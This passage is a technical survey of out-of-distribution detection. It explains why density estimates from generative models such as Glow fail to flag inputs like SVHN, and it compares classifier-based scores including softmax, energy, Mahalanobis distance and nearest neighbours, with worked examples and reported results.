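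Counting parameters shows how wasteful this can be. Suppose two classes each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in 1,000 dimensions, with the same covariance, which describes how the features vary together.

- The full density takes 1,000 numbers for each of the two means, 500,500 for the shared covariance and one for the proportions of the classes. The total is 502,501.
- The boundary depends only on the ratio of the two densities. The logarithm of each density contains the same quadratic term, so this term cancels, and what remains is a flat boundary of the form w · x + b = 0. It takes 1,000 numbers for w and one for b, or 1,001 in total.

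Density estimation can also fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary. Vapnik considers an equal mixture of two bell curves in one dimension, where the centre and width of one curve are unknown. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the values that make the data most probable. But centring the unknown curve on a single data point and making it ever narrower raises the likelihood without limit, whatever the other data are. People avoid this by setting a minimum width.

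A detector for Gaussian data usually needs more than the 1,001 numbers that are enough for the classifier. If there is a single normal class and the detector accepts inputs whose density is above some threshold, its boundary is an ellipsoid. Describing the ellipsoid takes 1,000 numbers for its centre and 500,500 for its shape, as many as the density itself. The classifier could drop the quadratic term because both densities it compared had the same one, but the detector has only one density, so the term doesn't cancel.

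In other cases the boundary is far simpler than the density. Kearns and colleagues consider distributions in which each output bit is 1 if at least one of a few hidden coin flips is 1. If an output bit can depend on three or more coins, computing the probability of a given string can be #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. But it is easy to check whether the string is possible at all:

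1. Set every coin that feeds a 0 in the string to 0.
2. Set all the other coins to 1.
3. Check that every 1 in the string has at least one coin set to 1.

When each output bit depends on only a few coins, the algorithm Kearns and colleagues describe can also learn from samples which coins affect which bits. A builder could then reject every impossible string, even though computing the probabilities of the possible strings would remain intractable.

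Detection doesn't require a density, but the boundary around normal inputs may or may not be simpler. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) look for the boundary directly in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. Their method, the one-class support vector machine, looks for a "simple" region that leaves out no more than a chosen share of the normal inputs. It describes the region using a subset of the training examples, which may be small. This works well if a simple region fits the data closely, but the builder has no guarantee that one does.

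Some evidence also suggests that a more expressive density model isn't necessarily a better detector. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) modelled the features learned by image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A mixture of Gaussians that ignored correlations within each component was better at flagging misclassified test images than two more flexible kinds of density model. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring those correlations would cut the covariance parameters from 500,500 to 1,000 per component. This evidence about detection is only indirect, because misclassified images are not the same as OOD inputs.

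### Turning detection into classification

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows how a builder can detect anomalies without estimating a density. The builder chooses a reference distribution μ and a threshold ρ. Let h(x) be the density of the normal data relative to μ, which measures how much more common normal inputs are around x than samples from μ. An input x is anomalous if h(x) is at most ρ.

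The builder then trains an ordinary classifier to tell real data from samples of μ. The real data get a total weight of s = 1/(1 + ρ), and the reference samples get the remaining 1 − s. In this mixture, the probability that an input at x is real is

s × h(x) / (s × h(x) + 1 − s),

which is above one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.25, then s is 0.8. An input with h(x) = 0.5 is real with probability 0.4/0.6, or 67%, so the detector accepts it. An input with h(x) = 0.1 is real with probability 0.08/0.28, or 29%, so the detector rejects it.

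Steinwart and colleagues prove that the classifier's error approaches the lowest achievable value exactly when the region it accepts approaches the correct one. A builder can therefore use standard classification algorithms and compare detectors on held-out data without labelled anomalies. The result also justifies the common practice of training against artificial anomalies, as long as they come from μ and have the right weight.

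One experiment used hourly summaries of a computer's outgoing network traffic over 16 months. A support vector machine trained this way did about as well as a mixture of Gaussians and much better than a single Gaussian or a one-class support vector machine. The comparison may be unfair to the one-class method, which doesn't use a reference distribution. On artificial data that were nearly Gaussian, the Gaussian models did best. Vapnik's advice therefore doesn't always hold. If the builder knows the right form for the density, estimating it can use the data efficiently.

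The reduction shows that detection against a fixed reference is a classification problem, but it can be a much harder one than the protected classifier solves. If the normal strings have even parity and the reference is uniform, a decision tree still needs 1,048,576 leaves to find the correct region. With the pseudorandom generator, no efficient algorithm can tell real data from the reference. The builder no longer has to estimate a density, but the boundary is as complicated as before.

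### What the reference assumes

The choice of μ and ρ determines what counts as an anomaly. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods implicitly take μ to be uniform. With a uniform μ, which inputs count as anomalous depends on how the builder measures them. Suppose that a normal measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, and that ρ is 0.5. Values of x up to 0.25 are then anomalous. If the builder records x<sup>2</sup> instead, the normal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with density 1, so none of the same inputs are anomalous.

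Another problem with a uniform reference is that random images look like static. A training set of them will almost never include a seven or a slashed zero, so the classifier learns little about where to draw the boundary near the real digits. Using pictures of other symbols as the reference would put the boundary in a more useful place, but only if future OOD inputs resemble those symbols.

If the reference is the true OOD distribution, h(x) is the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density, and no score can separate ID from OOD inputs better. Knowing the OOD distribution can also make the detector much smaller. In the Gaussian example, if the OOD inputs had the same covariance as the normal class but a different mean, the quadratic terms would cancel again, and the detector would need only 1,001 numbers.

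Steinwart and colleagues note that if the builder simply defines anomalies by μ and ρ, the definition can't be wrong. But if the builder wants to catch something specific, such as network intrusions, then μ and ρ are guesses about what intrusions look like. If the guesses are poor, the detector can separate real data from the reference almost perfectly and still be bad at catching intrusions, and more unlabelled data would not fix this.

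*GradPCA* (2025) argues for doing without a reference. It defines the ID distribution as the distribution of inputs that the model can classify correctly, and the ideal detector rejects everything outside that distribution's support, whatever the OOD distribution is. The detector then has to judge whether the classifier can handle an input rather than where the input came from, which can greatly change how large the detector must be. In the parity example, if the first bit is still the correct label for odd strings, the two-leaf classifier labels them correctly too and the detector can accept every string, but if the odd strings are corrupted messages whose first bit is meaningless, a tree needs all 1,048,576 leaves to reject them.

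## Do models that learn the whole input distribution solve the problem?

The obvious way to build a detector is to estimate the full density of the normal inputs, although a detector does not strictly need it. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed doing this for neural networks by training a second model on the inputs alone and withholding the prediction when that model gives an input a low density.

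For a long time nobody could estimate the density of images well enough to try this, but by 2018 three kinds of deep generative model could. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities to get the image's probability. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image and approximates its density. A normalizing flow such as Glow turns the image into Gaussian noise through a series of reversible steps, so it can compute the density exactly. Researchers call the density a model assigns to an input its likelihood.

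The difficulty with these models was mostly missing information, because training on normal inputs doesn't determine what the density should be for other inputs. The models were large enough and fast enough.

### House numbers that outscored the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then gave it SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072). Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

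| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN's images of house numbers a higher average log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. An average house number therefore had a density roughly 10<sup>994</sup> times that of an average CIFAR-10 image. PixelCNN and a VAE also assigned higher densities to the house numbers. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

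*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 when likelihood is used to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.917, but the detector would then accept random noise, which the original likelihood separates from CIFAR-10 perfectly.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so it "sits inside" CIFAR-10. An approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow implies that SVHN will get a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever the model's parameters. Moving all of an image's pixels towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood.

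### The empty centre

A Gaussian distribution shows how an input can have a very high density and still be one that the distribution almost never produces. Let the normal inputs have 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) × log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. At the centre this sum is 0. In a typical sample each squared coordinate averages 1, so the sum is about 3,072 and the log density is 1,536 nats lower than at the centre. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms.)

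For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance of a sample from the centre has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 78, so nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The chance that a sample comes within half the typical distance is less than one in 10<sup>424</sup>. The density is higher closer to the centre, but halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2<sup>3,072</sup>, which far outweighs the increase in density.

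If the centre of the distribution is a plain grey image, a density threshold accepts that image because it has the highest density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that something similar happens with images of house numbers. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives these images a high likelihood but never generates anything that looks like one.

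### Typicality tests and their failures

Their remedy is to reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Let H be the entropy, which is the average of −log p(x) over normal inputs. The test accepts x if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

In the Gaussian example, setting ε to 100 nats accepts about 99% of normal inputs and rejects the centre, whose log-density is 1,536 nats from the average.

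For real images, Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H from the training data and applied the test to the average over a batch of inputs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. But Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson point out in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely ID or entirely OOD.

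The test sometimes missed out-of-distribution data even in large batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value as those of faces, so the test could not separate them. It also had trouble separating pictures of letters from clothing when it used a PixelCNN trained on clothing.

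These failures are possible because the test reduces each image to one number. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, under a mild condition, every single-number score is no better than guessing on some OOD distributions. Suppose the OOD inputs in the Gaussian example are ordinary samples with all the minus signs removed. This leaves ‖x‖² unchanged, so the density threshold and the typicality test both have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Yet all 3,072 coordinates of an in-distribution input are positive with probability 2<sup>−3,072</sup>, so a detector that checked the signs would be almost perfect.

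Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical sequences have about 75 heads, so the test rejects a sequence of 100 heads. But that sequence is 3<sup>25</sup>, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. There may still be a good reason to reject 100 heads, such as a suspicion that someone has substituted a two-headed coin. But this is an assumption about the OOD inputs, and it can't be derived from the distribution of normal inputs.

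### Simple pictures and neighbouring pixels

Another explanation for the house numbers is that these models give high likelihoods to simple pictures. Serrà and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihood to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. When they made noise images blockier, the likelihood rose at each step. Across all their datasets, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its size after lossless compression was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

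They corrected for this by subtracting the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> p(x) − L(x).

A high S means that, compared with other images, a general-purpose compressor encodes this image well relative to the trained model, which suggests the image is OOD. The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
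|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well when the OOD images are simpler than the normal ones, but much less well for near-OOD images of similar complexity. Even the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates its performance, because Glow's corrected score already rates new CIFAR-10 images as somewhat abnormal compared with the training images. Those new images are ID, so the last row should be 0.5.

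Kirichenko and colleagues explain why flows assign high likelihoods to simple images. Each layer of a typical flow predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. If the predicted pixels form a checkerboard, the layer can predict each one from its neighbours. This works on almost any smooth image, so a flow trained only on images of clothing could also predict the pixels of handwritten digits.

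They then made this shortcut harder to use. Hiding the top or bottom half of the image was not enough, because an earlier layer learned to encode one half of the image in the other, where later layers could use it. Forcing the predictions through a narrow bottleneck worked better. A flow trained on clothing now gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed the same. But a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

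The flows were expressive enough to separate one dataset from another when Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. Ordinary training doesn't teach this separation, because it only rewards high density at the training images. Any density model can be altered to give a chosen set of OOD images a high density without changing its value at a single training image, so both versions score the same on the training objective.

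Detection improved a lot when Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. The AUROC was close to 1 for flows trained on faces or house numbers, but only 0.73 for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The classifier had learned these features from ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs, so this method adds information that the normal images did not provide.

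### A small error in the wrong place

Under the typicality account, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 might give house numbers a high density. Zhang and colleagues think this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. If the supports of the two distributions are disjoint, a house number's true density under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero, and the high likelihood is an error by the model.

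Even a tiny error can make a model assign higher probability to OOD images than to normal ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 100 OOD images that should have probability zero, but the model puts 0.1% of its probability on the OOD images. Each of them then has probability 0.001/100 = 10<sup>−5</sup>, about ten times that of a normal image. Yet 999 in 1,000 generated images are normal, and the average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only 0.001 nats. Someone who checked only the model's samples or its likelihood on test data would probably not notice the error. The same could happen with house numbers if there are far fewer possible smooth pictures than textured ones.

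*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised typicality test works well on the usual benchmarks, and concludes that the failures of likelihood are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may work because they compensate for the model's errors.

They concede that the assumption of disjoint supports can't be tested. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the supports overlap. This is true, but slight noise would give images of house numbers only a minuscule density, so it wouldn't explain why models assign them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Estimation error seems the better explanation here, and it fits the findings about simple pictures and neighbouring pixels,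 which describe where the errors occur and how flows come to make them.

However, better density estimation does not always improve detection. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues treated an existing Glow model as the true source of normal images, so they knew the exact density. When used to distinguish these images from CelebA faces, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96, while a partly trained copy had 0.98.

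### Why a perfect density gives no guarantee

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain even if the model made no errors, because density depends on how the builder represents the inputs.

Suppose that the builder records z = f(x) instead of x, where f is increasing and can be inverted. A short interval of width dx around x has probability p(x)dx. The function f stretches the interval to a width of f′(x)dx, but the interval still has the same probability. The density of z at that point is therefore

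p(x) / f′(x).

The builder can make this equal to almost any positive function s(x) by choosing f′(x) = p(x)/s(x). Take the earlier example of a measurement between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Recording x² makes the density flat. Recording x⁴ gives a density of 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which reverses the order completely:

| Input | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
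| x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three recordings contain the same information, but a density threshold would treat 0.25 as more suspicious than 1 in the first, equally suspicious in the second, and less suspicious in the third. A typicality test is no safer, because with the flat density every input has exactly the average log density, so the test accepts everything.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So training a model whose features follow a standard Gaussian doesn't solve the problem either. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which a change of coordinates makes density-based detection fail.

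The argument has limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that an input outside the support stays outside it in any coordinates, so a perfect model would still give it zero density. Digital images also come from a finite set, so each has a probability that relabelling can't change. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't carry over directly to this case, but note that the builder still has to choose how finely to divide the inputs. Although nobody would record images in coordinates designed to fool a detector, ordinary pixel values weren't chosen with detection in mind.

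A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because changing coordinates divides both by the same f′(x). The builder must then choose the second density, as in the reduction to classification by Steinwart and colleagues. The complexity correction is also such a ratio, and its second distribution comes from the compressor.

### Which repairs hold up

Likelihood ratios work only as well as the chosen background model. A popular method trains this second model on blurred or noisy copies of the normal images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2021) tested this with VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, using faces as the OOD images and varying only their brightness. With a Gaussian blur, the AUROC fell from 0.941 for very dark faces to 0.004 for very bright ones. With random noise, it rose from 0.010 to 0.870. The paper's proposed method instead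 estimates how much the model would change if it also trained on the test image. Its AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976.

Others use the gradient of the log density, which describes how quickly the density changes around an input. In the Gaussian example, the gradient has length ‖x‖, so it is zero at the centre and has length about 55 for normal inputs. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that using this length works well on various benchmarks, despite the criticism of typicality.

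Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, learn this gradient directly. But Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *EigenScore* that the problem with house numbers persists. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had smaller gradients on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and neither gradients nor likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) divides the squared length of the gradient by a measure of the density's curvature. In the Gaussian example this ratio is ‖x‖²/3,072, which is close to 1 for typical inputs and 0 at the centre. The detector learns which values are usual from ID data. It needs about a tenth as many runs of the diffusion model as most earlier methods, but on images its accuracy depends heavily on the diffusion model's training data. It also shares a weakness of typicality tests, because removing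 the minus signs from Gaussian samples would leave the ratio unchanged.

EigenScore instead adds noise to an image and measures how uncertain the diffusion model is about the original. Shoushtari and colleagues report an AUROC up to 5% better than the best competing method, and good results on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Their proof shows that a model trained on normal images does worse on OOD images than a model trained on those OOD images would. It doesn't establish their claim that the first model must, on average, make larger denoising errors on OOD images than on normal ones.

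In the Gaussian example, if the added noise has variance 1, the ideal denoiser halves every coordinate of the noisy input. Its average squared error per coordinate is 0.5 on normal inputs but 0.25 at the centre. Its uncertainty is the same for every input, so EigenScore would be no better than guessing. The good results on photographs therefore don't follow from the theory, and are evidence about photographs and trained networks.

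It is still unclear how the best generative detectors of 2025 and 2026 compare with classifier-based detectors. Barkley and colleagues report that SCOPED beats most diffusion-based detectors and comes close to the strongest, but this doesn't show how it would do against classifier-based ones. Serrà and colleagues noted in 2019 that classifier-based methods may have an advantage because they use labels. However, generative methods also work without labels.

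Recent work increasingly combines the density with other information. Barkley and colleagues accept Li and colleagues' objection that training on ID data alone is poorly matched to the task, and suggest adding a broader dataset. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) models the inputs of a scientific prediction model together with its outputs, so the detector accounts for the prediction task. *Geometry over Density* (2026) aims to work in a new domain from a few examples. According to the paper, traditional detectors need 50,000 to 200,000 examples and must be retrained. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that strong systems often combine methods, for instance by measuring distances between features from a diffusion model. A builder who already has a classifier can measure such distances in the classifier's features, without training a generative model.

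## Can the classifier double as the detector?

The easiest way to build a detector is to reuse the classifier. Detectors built this way, called post-hoc detectors, work directly on a trained network without retraining it (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

A neural classifier first turns the input x into a list of features h(x), often several hundred numbers. Its last layer then computes one number for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A detector can base its score on either the logits or the features. Both take little computation, so the difficulty is mostly missing information, because the classifier may not have learned the features that a detector needs.

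### Scores from the outputs

The softmax function turns the logits f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>K</sub> into class probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f<sub>y</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(f<sub>i</sub>).

Three output-based scores are common. For each, a higher value means "more normal".

- Maximum softmax probability: max<sub>y</sub> p(y | x)
- Maximum logit: max<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>
- Negative energy: log Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(f<sub>i</sub>)

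Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the softmax score discards the overall level of the logits. The maximum logit and the negative energy keep that information. For example, the logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a maximum probability of 98.7%, but their maximum logits are 10 and 5, and their negative energies are 10.01 and 5.01.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* because the overall level of a classifier's logits tends to be higher for ID inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a house number (0.99), but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, most of them textures, scenes or house numbers, switching from softmax to energy cut the average false-positive rate from 51%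 to 33% but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919.

### Scores from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and record their features.
2. Average the features of each class c to get its mean μ<sub>c</sub>.
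3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for the spread of the features around their class means, pooled over all classes.
4. Score a new input by M(x) = max<sub>c</sub> −(h(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (h(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>).

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The distance measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction, so a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance where the variance is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 100.

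As in the earlier Gaussian example, the covariance makes the detector larger than the classifier's last layer. With ten classes and 512 features, the last layer has 5,130 parameters, while the Mahalanobis score uses 136,448.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that a softmax classifier has the same form as the ideal classifier for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Other distributions lead to the same classifier, so this shows only that the features could be Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the features of a trained network and found that they were not Gaussian.

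Their own score doesn't need the assumption. It rescales every feature list to length 1 and computes −r<sub>k</sub>(x), where r<sub>k</sub>(x) is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example. For CIFAR-10 they set k to 50. With one CIFAR-10 classifier, the average false-positive rate across five OOD datasets was 58% for softmax, 38% for energy, 38% for Mahalanobis distance and 29% for nearest neighbours. The rates varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house numbers but 84% of the scenes in the Places365 dataset.

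These scores can do very well on far-OOD data. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the plain Mahalanobis score distinguished CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the pair on which the generative models failed, with an AUROC of 0.939. They raised this to 0.991 by slightly altering each input to increase its score and by combining scores from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation samples.

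### When a score matches the density

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when such scores are equivalent to a threshold on the density of normal inputs. They assume that each class is Gaussian, that all classes are equally common and that they share a covariance Σ. The log density is then, up to a constant,

GEM(x) = log Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−½ (x − μ<sub>j</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ<sub>j</sub>)),

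where the outer sum runs over the classes and x can stand for the features. A detector that uses this score makes exactly the same decisions as the density threshold. The other scores generally do not.

If two classes have means −2 and 2 and variance 1 on a single feature x, the ideal classifier can use the logits −2x − 2 and 2x − 2.

| x | GEM | Softmax | Negative energy | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
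| 0 | −1.3 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.9997 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 1.0000 | 6.0 | −4 |
| 10 | −32.0 | 1.0000 | 18.0 | −64 |

An input at 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class, but it gets a more normal score than an input at the class mean under both softmax and energy. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that energy is aligned with the density, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities, and the training loss depends only on those probabilities. The Mahalanobis score correctly ranks 10 last. Its only error is that 0 and 4 get the same score, although the density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute to it.

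GEM and half the Mahalanobis score differ by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, so they behave almost identically in practice. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, both had a false-positive rate of 57%, compared with 74% for energy and 80% for softmax. With CIFAR-10, energy had a lower rate than GEM, 33% compared with 37%, even though only GEM has a proof. This suggests that the proof's assumptions do not hold closely enough for it to establish which score works better in practice.

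Morteza and Li also consider OOD inputs that follow another Gaussian with the same covariance. As the OOD mean moves away from every class, the average of exp(GEM) over OOD inputs falls to zero. In the single-class case, as the OOD mean moves towards the class mean, the difference between the ID and OOD averages disappears. This fits the success on far-OOD data, though the result is about average scores, not error rates.

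### Confident mistakes and ambiguous photographs

Li and colleagues object to using the classifier as a detector at all, an argument they repeat in the conference paper *Position* (2025). Output-based scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign, and feature-based scores measure how unusual the input's features are. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, so a detector that uses either score can fail even when the classifier works well.

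A classifier can fail as a detector by assigning high confidence to the wrong label. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate automobiles from trucks, then tested it on dogs. It was about as confident that the dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Larger classifiers, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, were also so confident about pictures of striped textures that output-based scores detected them little better than chance. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

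The detector can also fail in the opposite way, when the classifier is rightly unsure about a normal input. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the AUROC was about 0.6. A better classifier would not necessarily raise it, because the uncertainty is correct.

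They report similar trouble with language. A model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither was 96% accurate on ID data. At the usual threshold, it accepted 95% or more of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so a builder might want the model to answer them. A dataset of questions and possible answers is a fairer test, and detectors using the model's outputs accepted 83% to 88% of the examples in it.

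### Finding the direction that matters

Feature-based scores fail when the classifier never learned the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Output-based scores can't recover the difference between dogs and cats either, because the network computes the logits from the same features.

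Even when the features do contain the difference between normal and OOD inputs, variation in hundreds of other features can hide it. Suppose one normal class has d independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD features differ only in that their mean is shifted by 10 in one direction. The squared distance of a normal input from the mean averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), and the shift adds 100 to that average. In 100 dimensions, this is about seven standard deviations, and using the squared distance to detect OOD inputs gives an AUROC above 0.999. The AUROC falls to 0.93 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.69 in 10,000.

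A detector that measured only the shifted direction would have an AUROC of almost 1 in every case. But it would do no better than chance if the next OOD dataset shifted in a different direction, and the ID data gives no reason to choose one direction over another. Morteza and Li also found in their own simulations that detection became harder as the dimension or the number of classes grew.

Li and colleagues measured both problems on real features, using four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two vision transformers) and three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals). For each combination of classifier and dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD features, and tested it on held-out examples. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD examples.

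They then computed the directions in which the combined ID and OOD features varied most and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the choice did not transfer. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most against ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of the other two datasets. A builder who doesn't know the OOD data can't choose directions this way, and so can't count on the 10-point gain.

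*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) addresses Li and colleagues' argument directly and mostly supports it. It proves that when a Gaussian detector is fitted to ID data alone and the OOD inputs differ only in their mean, the AUROC depends on the Mahalanobis length of the shift and not on its direction. In 19 experimental settings with images, text and documents, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors without those labels usually did worse. The gap in AUROC was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near-OOD data, and 0.29 in the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware.

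These gaps suggest that the missing information often matters little, but occasionally matters a great deal. Balachandran also shows that a bad result can come from a flawed benchmark. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, but the "OOD" memos belonged to a class in the training data. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911.

### What the oracle leaves open

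A nonlinear score can sometimes separate ID from OOD features where the linear oracle fails, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. Suppose half of the ID inputs have a feature close to −2, half have it close to 2, and the OOD inputs have it close to 0. Every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates ID from OOD inputs almost perfectly. Feature-based methods are limited by the overlap between the ID and OOD features. If a cat and a dog have identical features, no score computed from those features can separate them. The oracle may overestimate this overlap.

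The limit also applies only to the features the detector is given, here those of the last layer before the logits. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers sometimes gave better detection, and retraining can change the features altogether. Without using OOD data, Sun and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. The average false-positive rate of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 29% to 11%, and classification accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.1%. Near-OOD detection was still much harder, and the detector accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 images.

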